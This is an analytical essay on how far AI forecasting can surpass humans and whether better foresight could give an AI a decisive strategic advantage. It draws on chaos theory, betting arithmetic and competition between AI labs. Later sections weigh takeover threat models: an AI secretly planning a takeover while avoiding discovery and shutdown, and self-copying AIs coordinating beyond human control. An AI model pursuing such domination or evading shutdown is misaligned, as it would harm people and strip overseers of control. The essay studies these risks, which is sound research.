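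The forecasters who gave 5% in summer 2026 had already seen AI reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad a year earlier and its FrontierMath score rise from 2% to about 40% in roughly a year. A 5% forecast may have been reasonable for such a hard problem, and one miss is weak evidence of bias. But according to Alexander, forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests they have been slow to learn from their errors. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts then improved, so at least some of the bias was avoidable.

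## Theory: how far any forecaster could improve

Forecasters of AI progress could have avoided some of their errors by learning faster from earlier ones. Even the best possible forecaster would have made other errors, because no one knew enough at the time to predict the outcome. The larger the unavoidable share of error in today's best forecasts, the less room AI systems have to outperform the best human forecasters.

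### Irreducible uncertainty

Irreducible uncertainty is the part of the expected Brier score that skill cannot remove. If *p* is the best estimate anyone could make, that part is *p*(1 − *p*) on the 0–1 scale. Its average over a set of questions is the lowest score any forecaster can expect on them. Tetlock has called this limit the "optimal forecasting frontier".

Nobody knows *p* for real events, so we can't tell from a forecaster's record how close they came to the limit. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. If every event had a 70% chance given everything knowable, nobody could have expected to do better. But perhaps half the events had a 95% chance and half had a 45% chance. Someone who could tell the two groups apart would expect to score 0.15, yet the first forecaster's record would look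 the same in both cases.

The limit also depends on what information the forecaster has. Whether a coup will happen next week is very uncertain to a newspaper reader, but much less so to the colonels planning it. An AI system with access to private data could therefore exceed the limit for forecasters who rely on public news.

### The case that people are near the limit

The best-known claim that people have little room to improve comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard chess as an exception, where computers far outperform people because the game rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do. In many other areas, they expect that the irreducible error is high and that people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully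 outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

The present parity between the best AI systems and top forecasters fits this prediction, but we would also see it if AI were passing through the human level on its way up. The essay gives no measurement of the irreducible error in geopolitics and acknowledges that its prediction is imprecise. It leaves open how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration, so an AI that beat human forecasters only by being better calibrated might not count as evidence against the prediction.

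They make a parallel prediction that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction looks weaker since Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The result doesn't refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly.

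An older argument comes from *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have high "validity", meaning stable relationships between the cues an expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those relationships. Firefighting has fairly high validity, while long-term political forecasting has almost none. Kahneman and Klein point out that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the 20th century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

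Their main evidence is that the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study could not beat well-read amateurs at long-term forecasting. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because experts can fail for lack of feedback as well as for lack of validity. An intelligence analyst, for example, often never learns whether an assessment was right. Low validity would stop an AI too, but poor feedback need not, since developers can train a model on thousands of resolved questions. In later results, specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than other people did over periods of up to 25 years, which suggests that validity is above zero for at least some subjects.

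Kahneman and Klein also thought that conflict was partly predictable. They grouped warfare with poker, as an activity that is very uncertain but regular enough for good moves to reliably improve the odds.

### The 2010 market study

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with basic statistical models to measure how much more accurate sophisticated forecasting is than a simple rule. The comparison covered more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

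The football model needs only three numbers, the historical chance of a home win (58%) and the share of its last 16 games that each team won. It takes the home team's share minus the visitor's and adds half the difference to 58%. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitor won 4, the home team's chance of winning is 58% + ½(75% − 25%) = 83%. The film model uses the number of screens a film opens on and the number of web searches for it in the week before.

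The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures how far a forecast typically misses. The simplest guess is the same for every game or film.

| | Simplest guess | Simple model | Market | Market's advantage over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, difference in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 3% |
| Films, logarithm of opening revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 6% |

In baseball, the market and the simple model had the same error to two decimal places. Goel and colleagues conclude that returns to information diminish steeply and that prediction may have severe limits.

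Scott Alexander disputes this reading in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so sport is unusually hard to predict, and even a large relative improvement in forecasting looks small in absolute terms. In football, a simple model based on which teams were playing and how good they were cut the error by 0.8 points, and the market cut it by another 0.4. The model explains about 11% of the variation in results, and the market about 16%.

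Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams. They repeated the test on games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least 9, and the market's lead stayed small. But many of those games were still closely matched. By their formula, a team with 9 wins has a 64% chance of beating a team with 7 wins when playing at home, and a 48% chance when playing away.

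The film result is better evidence for diminishing returns, because nobody designs films to earn similar amounts. Two easily obtained numbers explained about 87% of the variation in revenue (on a logarithmic scale), and the market explained about 88%. But the market's typical error was a factor of 1.9, so a film with a market forecast of $10 million might well earn $5 million or $19 million. The study doesn't show whether the remaining error was irreducible or whether the market and the two-number model lacked the same knowable facts.

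The size of the effect in football clearly doesn't carry over to politics. Alexander calculates that betting markets on football improve on a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 on the Brier scale, while professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on it by 0.13. But much of that larger gain must come from easy questions, such as his example "Will the US bomb Canada in the next month?", to which anyone can safely assign a probability below 1%. A big improvement over 50% therefore shows that political questions are more predictable than football games, but not that the best forecasters could still improve a lot.

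Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, still expects a low ceiling. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most predictions people care about to predicting next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly better than people at making them. But he expects AI to become far better than people at most other things, so in his view a plateau in forecasting would not support Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology. He limits his claim to the next couple of years and allows that a true superintelligence might be different.

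### Chaos and the forecasting horizon

Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system, one in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *τ* days, an initial error *e* reaches a size *E*, at which the forecast becomes useless, after

*T* = *τ* × log₂(*E* ÷ *e*)

days. Suppose for illustration that errors double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely then adds 2 × log₂(10) = 6.6 days to the useful forecast. Another tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. Adding a full month would take measurements about 33,000 times as precise.

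A more intelligent forecaster can build a better model and so use more of the information in the measurements, but cannot change how fast errors in those measurements grow. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this limits how well any intelligence can forecast, because no instrument is perfectly precise and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale. They report that detailed weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

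Pinball becomes unpredictable much sooner. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 244 million, to the size of a bumper. Someone who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path for between three and four bounces. Knowing the position a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces.

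Tetlock said in a class published by Edge (2015) that Kahneman had raised a similar idea about political forecasting. The statistician Persi Diaconis had found that it takes about seven shuffles to randomise a perfectly ordered deck of cards. A person who saw the original order has a big advantage after one shuffle and almost none after seven, however good their memory.

Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but the average July rainfall is easy to estimate. Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such statistical patterns. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so this approach fails too.

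How far chaos limits political forecasting is much less certain. Heninger and Johnson think it probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, but they acknowledge that this is harder to prove for messy systems than for simple ones. Their essay gives no doubling time for errors in politics, and we can't infer from the ten-day limit for weather whether the limit for elections is ten weeks or ten years. Many political questions also need less detail than a weather forecast. A forecaster can predict that a government with a large majority will survive until spring without predicting each vote.

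Critics accept the mathematics but dispute its importance. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* agrees that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead, but denies that such limits would stop an AI from outsmarting people. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* adds that the more someone can control events, the less they need long-range forecasts. A pinball player doesn't plan 12 bounces ahead, because they can use the flippers to correct the ball's course whenever it comes back down. Another commenter, on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, distinguishes the claim that no intelligence can predict everything from the claim that no intelligence can predict much more than people do.

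### The case for headroom

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to assume that people are near them. His evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, where superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting, spread over many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Forecasting three times as far ahead therefore did not require an enormous increase in effort.

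This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit. If their errors had come from a chaotic process in which errors double every two days, matching their accuracy 200 days further ahead would have required starting information about 10³⁰ times as precise, so something more ordinary must have limited their accuracy. But the superforecasters could have been close to the limit. In Satopää and colleagues' analysis, about half of their advantage over untrained individuals came from reducing noise, and a forecaster who has removed nearly all the noise can't gain much more that way.

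Sotala also describes how an AI might do better than the best people. Human experts can usually hold only about three causal factors in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop, whereas computer models can handle thousands of variables. An AI could investigate many parts of a question at once and combine the results without the reading and writing that slow down a human team. It could also write down its model and correct it after each failure.

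His example is a professor who used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The professor was right about much of it but did not foresee that the government would be slow to close unproductive factories. A revised model could add the government's caution as a variable.

Today's systems already search and reason in parallel, but there is little evidence so far that larger causal models help them. In the WorldReasoner test, adding a map of causes and effects to ordinary search made forecasts worse. Extra variables help only if the forecaster knows roughly how they interact, and in politics there may be too little data to learn this.

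Superforecasters' precision is some further evidence that a forecaster could do better than they do. Sotala cites Tetlock's finding that superforecasters' forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5%. They could therefore distinguish probabilities less than 5 percentage points apart, and a forecaster with more information might make even finer distinctions.

### Alexander's three anchors

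Alexander estimates how much forecasting could improve, and gives a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best human forecasters instead of levelling off near them. He uses a Metaculus scale on which always answering 50% scores about −20, GPT-4 scores 0, and a perfect forecaster scores about 100. He puts the best AI systems at about 30, professional forecasters at 35, and the best human team, Samotsvety, at 40 to 50 under ideal conditions.

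He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about where AI might stop:

- **Markets.** If the best AI improves on the best people by as much as the 2010 markets improved on simple models, it reaches 56.
- **Samotsvety.** If it beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats other professionals, it reaches 65.
- **Chess.** The best programs can now beat top players despite a handicap of 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to 3. Three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. If AI beats Samotsvety by three times the gap between Samotsvety and other professionals, he estimates that it reaches 85.

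To make these scores easier to interpret, he imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. On average, the three AIs would give the event 54%, 56% and 62%.

An average of 54% can reflect a larger improvement than it seems to, because the AI's individual forecasts can be further from 50%. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says either 64% or 36%, equally often, on questions where the market says 50%. Among the events that happen, the forecaster said 64% in 64% of cases and 36% in the rest, so the average is 0.64² + 0.36² = 0.54. The last two columns of the table extend this reference's calculation to the other anchors, for which Alexander gives only the averages.

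| Anchor | Score | Average probability given to the true outcome | Equivalent calibrated forecasts | Expected Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

Even the weakest of these forecasters would favor the correct outcome on nearly two-thirds of the questions that the market puts at 50%. The same 54% average could come from a forecaster who agrees with the market on seven questions out of eight and says 90% or 10% on the eighth. Whether either kind of edge brings money or power is a separate question.

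The gains would also be smaller on the many contest questions where the market price is close to 0% or 100%. If a market correctly puts an event's probability at 95%, even perfect foresight could improve the expected Brier score by only 0.0475, compared with 0.25 at 50%.

The anchors are very rough. Alexander says that some of the reference scores are guesses and that he relied on AI for much of the arithmetic. The second and third anchors depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. He seems to use 50 for the second, which puts the team 15 points above other professionals. The same figures would give 95 for the third (chess) anchor (50 + 3 × 15) instead of 85. A reviewer told him that 40 was more realistic, since 50 relies on the team's own account of its record. At 40, the second anchor falls to 45 and the third to 55, which leaves much less room for improvement.

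A deeper problem with the chess comparison is that chess, unlike politics, has no hidden information or chance events, so a perfect player could in principle work out every position. We can learn something about human calculation from how far people fall short of perfect chess, but we can't use that gap to estimate how much of politics anyone could predict.

Alexander argues more convincingly that some questions are more predictable than others. Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend largely on facts about technology and economics that a sufficiently able forecaster could work out, whereas a football game between equal teams depends mostly on luck. Geopolitical forecasting may therefore have no single limit on accuracy, and a combined result for all kinds of question could hide large gains on some.

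### What to look for from 2027

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that we would have a good idea within a year of whether AI forecasting levels off, and would know within two. If the best systems start from a score of about 30 and keep gaining 0.9 points a month, they will reach about 45 by the end of 2027 and 56 around the start of 2029. A plateau would mean that scores stop rising near the professionals' 35 even as the underlying models keep improving at other tasks.

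Several other observations would help to tell the two possibilities apart:

| Observation | Plateau | Continued gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bots against professionals on the same new questions | The difference stays near zero for several seasons | The bots win repeatedly, by a growing margin |
| New models in an unchanged scaffold | Better at mathematics and coding, no better at forecasting | Better at forecasting too |
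| More search, reasoning time or training | Accuracy stops rising | Accuracy keeps rising |
| Forecasts made months ahead | No more accurate than today's at the same distance | As accurate as today's forecasts made weeks ahead |
| Forecasts combined with the market price | No better than the price alone | Clearly better than the price alone |

Contests will need many questions to detect a modest lead. Suppose the professionals forecast 50% on every question and the AI forecasts as in the table of anchors. To have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant lead on the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, the AI would need about 380 questions for the first anchor, 240 for the second and 110 for the third. FutureEval's professionals answered only 99 questions in spring 2026, and most real questions are less informative than the ones assumed here. A tie in one 2027 season could therefore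 rule out an enormous AI advantage but not a moderate one.

Market prices will also become a less useful benchmark as AI systems do more of the trading. If prices improve along with AI forecasts, the gap between them will stay small and AI progress will seem to have plateaued. Comparing AI forecasts with those of a panel of people who answer the same questions at the same time without AI would avoid this problem.

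A plateau in AI forecasting accuracy would not prove that the remaining error is irreducible. AI systems learn from human writing and often see human forecasts, so they might stall near the human level because they copy human mistakes. The case for a real limit would be stronger if systems with different training data and no access to market prices all stopped improving at about the same accuracy.

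Both sides should also agree in advance on what counts as a meaningful lead. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. AI could meet this standard either by beating superforecasters or by getting a lower Brier score than a respected forecasting platform on a representative set of questions. By that date, no contest had shown a clear win over superforecasters, and the lead of Cassi's system over the market price on ForecastBench was open to dispute. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* nevertheless says Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already false or soon will be.

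Even with a precise measurement, people might disagree about how much a small improvement matters. Goel and colleagues doubt that a few percentage points matter much for policy or business, because a forecast is only one of many sources of error in a decision. Alexander, however, says he would be "very excited" by a gain of four points, since he usually consults a market to learn whether a chance is closer to 55% or 75%.

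## From better forecasts to decisive strategic advantage: testing the argument

A gain of a few percentage points over the market could be worth a fortune or almost nothing, depending on what its owner can do with it. The argument that superior foresight would give an AI, or whoever controls it, a decisive strategic advantage needs four premises:

1. AI will far exceed people in general intelligence.
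2. Far greater intelligence will produce much better forecasts.
3. Much better forecasts will produce much better plans.
4. One actor's lead will be large, exclusive and lasting enough for it to dominate everyone else.

All four premises have to be true for the argument to work. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance. But rejecting the argument doesn't rule out a decisive strategic advantage, because an AI could gain one in ways that have little to do with forecasting.

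### Premise 1: far greater intelligence

This premise is easier to defend than it was when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, because AI has now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. As Sotala notes, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in almost every field that matters. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which abilities count as intelligence.

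The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls someone pointing out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The definition makes intelligence mean the same thing as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent. Patel adds that AI systems are improving through training on valuable tasks such as coding, which he thinks is only weakly connected to gaining power.

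Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this kind of objection in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice, not nerds from pop stars. They argue that charisma also comes from the brain, so an AI that surpassed people at everything brains do would be more charismatic too.

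Either definition is reasonable, but the argument has to use the same one throughout. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's broad definition, the later premises are easy to accept, but success in mathematics and coding is only partial evidence for the first premise. Epoch AI found that even the leading models still tend to rely on their first attempts at research tasks. Under the narrow definition, the first premise has strong support, but claims about forecasting and planning then need separate evidence.

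### Premise 2: much better forecasts

More intelligent people forecast somewhat better, and so do more capable AI models. The dispute is over how far this goes.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos would also rule out human planning, since they assume that planning needs prediction and that chaos makes prediction impossible. People can plan because much of the world is regular enough to predict. A sceptic about superhuman foresight therefore has to show that people have already found nearly all of this regularity, which nobody has done.

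Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that a superintelligence would need to be omniscient. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* (from If Anyone Builds It), they give the example of extremely advanced aliens who visit us and estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate would be wrong, but we could not tell whether it was too high or too low, because the aliens would already have allowed for anything we could think of. They call a forecaster "efficient" relative to someone else if that person cannot predict any of the forecaster's mistakes. Most investors, for example, cannot predict errors in the prices of heavily traded shares.

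This plausibly describes a superhuman forecaster, but it does not establish the premise. If most of the uncertainty about a war is irreducible, a forecaster could be efficient relative to every human expert yet only slightly more accurate than the best of them.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields. But they expect its advantage to shrink as plans extend further into the future, because forecasting errors grow until even the best model does no better than a simple rule. They cite Tetlock's advice to skip both "clocklike" questions, which simple rules can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer. Extra ability helps most with questions between the two, whereas taking over the world would require plans that span years and involve many people.

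Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is less convincing. In data from Swedish army entrance tests, male doctors scored an average of 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, economists 1.0, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

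But leaders would have such extreme scores only if almost nothing else mattered. Suppose companies choose the most suitable man in every thousand, and suitability correlates with the test at only 0.25. The chosen men would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, almost exactly the figure for heads of large companies. The Swedish data are compatible with intelligence mattering about as much for leadership as it does for forecasting. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest. These data show who gets the jobs but don't measure how well they do them.

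### Premise 3: much better plans

Chess shows how much a better planner can achieve with fewer resources. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could start without a rook and still beat most opponents. The greater the difference in skill, the more pieces he could start without. If strategy in the real world works the same way, a superintelligence could start with little money and no army and still defeat its opponents.

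A handicap can also be too large for any skill to overcome. In the discussion of Heninger's pinball essay, one commenter notes that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Another replies that people are giving AI as many stones as they can. Both points seem right, so the outcome would depend on resources as well as intelligence.

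Good forecasts are only one part of a plan. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a goal. Steering requires conditional and causal forecasts, and AI systems have a much more limited track record on these than on ordinary contest questions. It also requires someone to notice useful options, commit the right amount of resources and carry out the plan.

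Trading gives some evidence of how much forecasting and acting can differ. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tested language models that could search for news and place their own trades on live prediction markets. According to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), six frontier models each started with $10,000 on Kalshi and lost between 16% and 31% over 57 days. The results do not show whether bad forecasts or bad trading caused the losses. *Beyond Forecasting* also describes a system that uses a language model to forecast and fixed rules to choose markets, set stakes and limit risk. A fair comparison would test both kinds of system on the same markets at the same prices, but nobody has run one yet.

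In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of AI agents trading cryptocurrency over about six months. About 43% of the agents' positions moved at least 3% in their favour within a day, yet about half of those positions ended in a loss. A mechanical rule for taking profits and cutting losses would have secured gains that the agents failed to keep, improving the result by 0.39% per position. The 43% isn't proof of good forecasting, because volatile prices often move 3% in a day. Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 real trading situations with several frontier models and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions.

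Barak and Edelman propose a broader test with two imaginary companies. One is run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other by an AI. An AI adviser can explain a proposal in terms people understand, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that only a vast tree of moves and countermoves could justify, so the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that the second company would win, because chance events would upset such plans. They also note that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so the human executive could use many of the AI's best ideas.

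The point about checking works better for engineering than for strategy. Anyone with the right training can check a proof line by line, but the only sure way to check a claim that a rival will back down is to act on it. A human who insists on understanding each step may also act too slowly. One reader of the essay adds that an AI needs only a single winning strategy, whereas Barak and Edelman must argue that no such strategy exists.

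Patel is doubtful because power, in his view, depends on other people's cooperation. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. A president is powerful because millions of people accept the government's authority, and a brilliant plan is useless if nobody will obey you. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with a country's success. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through normal commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

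His readers reply that a single AI is already something like a company, since it can copy itself and share its memories. If the copies share the same aims, they may not need the trust and legal authority that human organisations depend on. They would still need people's cooperation for anything they could not do themselves, so Patel's objection weakens as machines take over more physical work.

### How small edges add up

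The best case for premise 3 is that a forecaster with a modest edge can do extremely well by using it many times, without brilliant long-range plans. Suppose a market offers even odds on a series of events, and a calibrated forecaster can pick the winning side 64% of the time. That rate corresponds to the most cautious of Alexander's three guesses about where AI forecasting might level off.

If the forecaster wins a share *p* of bets at even odds, the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run is 2*p* − 1, or 28% of current capital when *p* is 64%. Each win multiplies capital by 1.28 and each loss multiplies it by 0.72. The expected growth in the logarithm of capital is

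0.64 × ln(1.28) + 0.36 × ln(0.72) = 0.0397

per bet. Over 100 independent bets this adds up to 3.97, and e^3.97 is about 53, so the typical result is a 53-fold gain. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| Bets won | Best stake | Typical multiple after 100 bets | Bets needed for a 50-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | 1.08 | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 10% | 1.65 | about 780 |
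| 64% | 28% | 53 | about 100 |
| 74% | 48% | about 160,000 | about 33 |

Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so a forecaster with half the edge needs about four times as many bets for the same growth. An AI that can place thousands of bets may therefore profit from an edge too small for a person to use.

Even with a 64% success rate, a forecaster has about a 9% chance of losing money over 100 bets. Overconfidence is more dangerous than bad luck. If the forecaster believes the success rate is 64% but it is really 57%, staking 28% of capital on each bet produces no growth. At 55%, which is still better than chance, 100 such bets would typically lose about 70% of the capital. These figures also assume that the bets are independent, and a hundred bets that all depend on how fast AI improves are closer to one large bet.

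Many strategic decisions can be made only once. A government can't start the same war a hundred times and get the average result, and it often can't limit the stake to 28% of what it owns. If it risks everything on a plan with a 64% chance of success, it has a 36% chance of ruin. If it does this ten times, its chance of surviving all ten is about 1%. Better foresight would improve these odds and would often show that the best decision is not to gamble, but it could not make a single gamble produce steady growth.

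### Why the Kalshi fortune did not repeat

The nearest real example of this kind of growth is the start-up founder's AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, an increase of about 57,000-fold. At even odds with a 64% success rate, this would take about 276 bets, or slightly more than one a day.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again and reach $200 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar systems had begun competing for the rest. The story of the original $35 is also one success from a field with many entrants, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

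Market depth limits growth even without competitors. Alexander says that a trader can typically put only a few thousand dollars into a badly priced market before the price corrects. Suppose the limit is $5,000. Once capital reaches about $18,000, a 28% bet exceeds that limit, so growth stops being exponential and each bet earns $1,400 on average. Reaching $2 million would then take about 1,400 more bets, which is feasible for an AI that can bet on hundreds of markets a week, but reaching $200 billion would take more than 140 million.

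A trader can also make only a limited amount of money from one piece of information because, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain, buying an underpriced share pushes its price up. Stock and government bond markets can absorb far more money than Kalshi, but pricing mistakes there are harder to find because more people are looking for them.

Political and military opponents adapt similarly. A deception may work once, but then the other side watches for it. An AI could stay ahead for longer if it kept finding new weaknesses, but each success would give its opponents another reason to work together against it.

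### Steering without long-range foresight

Barak and Edelman's objection to elaborate long-term plans matters much less if an AI doesn't need such plans. Someone who can act, observe the result and correct the next step may be able to control a system that nobody could predict far ahead.

Heninger calculates that an error of a tenth of a millimetre in a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so a forecast is useless after four bounces. But a machine that could measure the ball just as precisely after each bounce and nudge it back on course would need to predict only one bounce at a time. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before each correction and then shrink again, however long the game lasted.

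Real players can't touch the ball between bounces, but they do something similar. Heninger says professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. In a reply, the writer Gwern argues that good players can keep this up almost indefinitely, so a limit on prediction doesn't set a useful limit on the score. He treats speed, quality of prediction and power of intervention as substitutes, so a controller that reacts fast enough can manage with crude forecasts and gentle corrections. In fusion reactors, for example, plasma would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems did not keep adjusting it. Rapid vibration can even hold a pendulum upright without any forecast of how it will fall.

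Economists have studied the same trade-off in planning. The American Economic Association describes a model by Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen in which planners can adjust their decisions as new information arrives. A farmer who chooses a crop once a year needs a good forecast for the whole season, while a government adapting to climate change can revise its plans many times. In the model, short-range forecasts can matter much more than long-range ones, even when sudden changes of course are expensive.

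This also answers one of Barak and Edelman's technical arguments. They note that training an AI to pursue distant goals is hard if it receives a reward only at the end. With a 5% chance of hitting a dead end at each step, it would complete a 100-step plan only 0.6% of the time, so it would rarely receive a reward to learn from. An AI that can reach a distant goal through a series of short, measurable steps avoids much of this difficulty.

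Control, though, requires the controller to see results quickly, have enough power to change them, and survive its mistakes. An AI secretly planning a takeover could not run many open experiments, because one discovery might lead people to shut it down. Unlike the plasma in a reactor, its opponents could also observe and correct. A government under attack changes its passwords, moves its forces and calls its allies. Fast feedback therefore helps most where an AI can act much sooner than the people trying to stop it, such as in computer networks, and least where it has to wait for elections or for factories to be built.

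### Premise 4: a large, exclusive and lasting lead

Even excellent plans would not bring domination if rivals had equally good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that as two minds with the same information get better at prediction, their predictions converge, because there is only one reality to predict. This counts against a lasting lead in forecasting. A leader close to the limit of accuracy has little room to improve, while its rivals can still catch up. To keep a large lead, the leader would need secret information or some way to hold the others back.

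Forecasting systems already have close competitors, with several companies' systems near the top of the public contests. Alexander thinks the specialised start-ups have little protection against larger AI companies that copy their methods. Barak and Edelman argue that people facing a powerful long-term planner would by then have AI tools of their own for writing software, securing networks and analysing decisions. To take control, an AI would have to be stronger than humanity equipped with those tools.

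The strongest argument for a lasting lead starts from AI research rather than forecasting. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first actor to automate AI research could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one, because each improved system would help build the next. A common reply is that other projects would stay close behind and form coalitions against the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) presents this reply and argues against it.

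One of the main counterarguments is that secrets may spread too slowly for rivals to keep up. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that people leak and steal ideas at human speed. If the leader makes progress at 100 times the normal rate, a rival working from month-old stolen plans is more than eight years of normal progress behind. But this assumes that the leader has already sped up enormously while its rivals have not. If several projects speed up together, the same month's delay matters much less.

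Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a large lead is hard to achieve because followers can catch up more easily than the leader can advance the frontier, partly by learning from the leader's models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On the knowledge test MMLU, the gap fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points during 2024. These figures show that an early lead can disappear, but later leads might not, since the figures are old and gaps on a test naturally shrink when both sides approach full marks.

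Having better AI models is also only part of the competition. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma modelled how a temporary lead might become permanent. In his model, the leader and its follower compete in AI capabilities, economic use of AI and computing infrastructure. A follower with equally good AI models may still lack the data centres to run them and the businesses to use them. Sytsma finds three routes to a decisive advantage, only one of which is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research.

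A lead must be larger to be decisive against an enemy with nuclear weapons. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of an enemy's 100 missiles, and the attempts are independent. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. With a 99.9% chance for each missile, it would be 90%, but nobody could test the whole attack in advance, and one unexpected fault might save many missiles at once. An attacker who foresaw these risks might decide not to strike.

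Some actors also decline to use a lead. Pimpale recalls in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that for several years after the Second World War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Senior officers proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. President Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly be willing to use it. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition, which separates having an advantage from choosing to use it.

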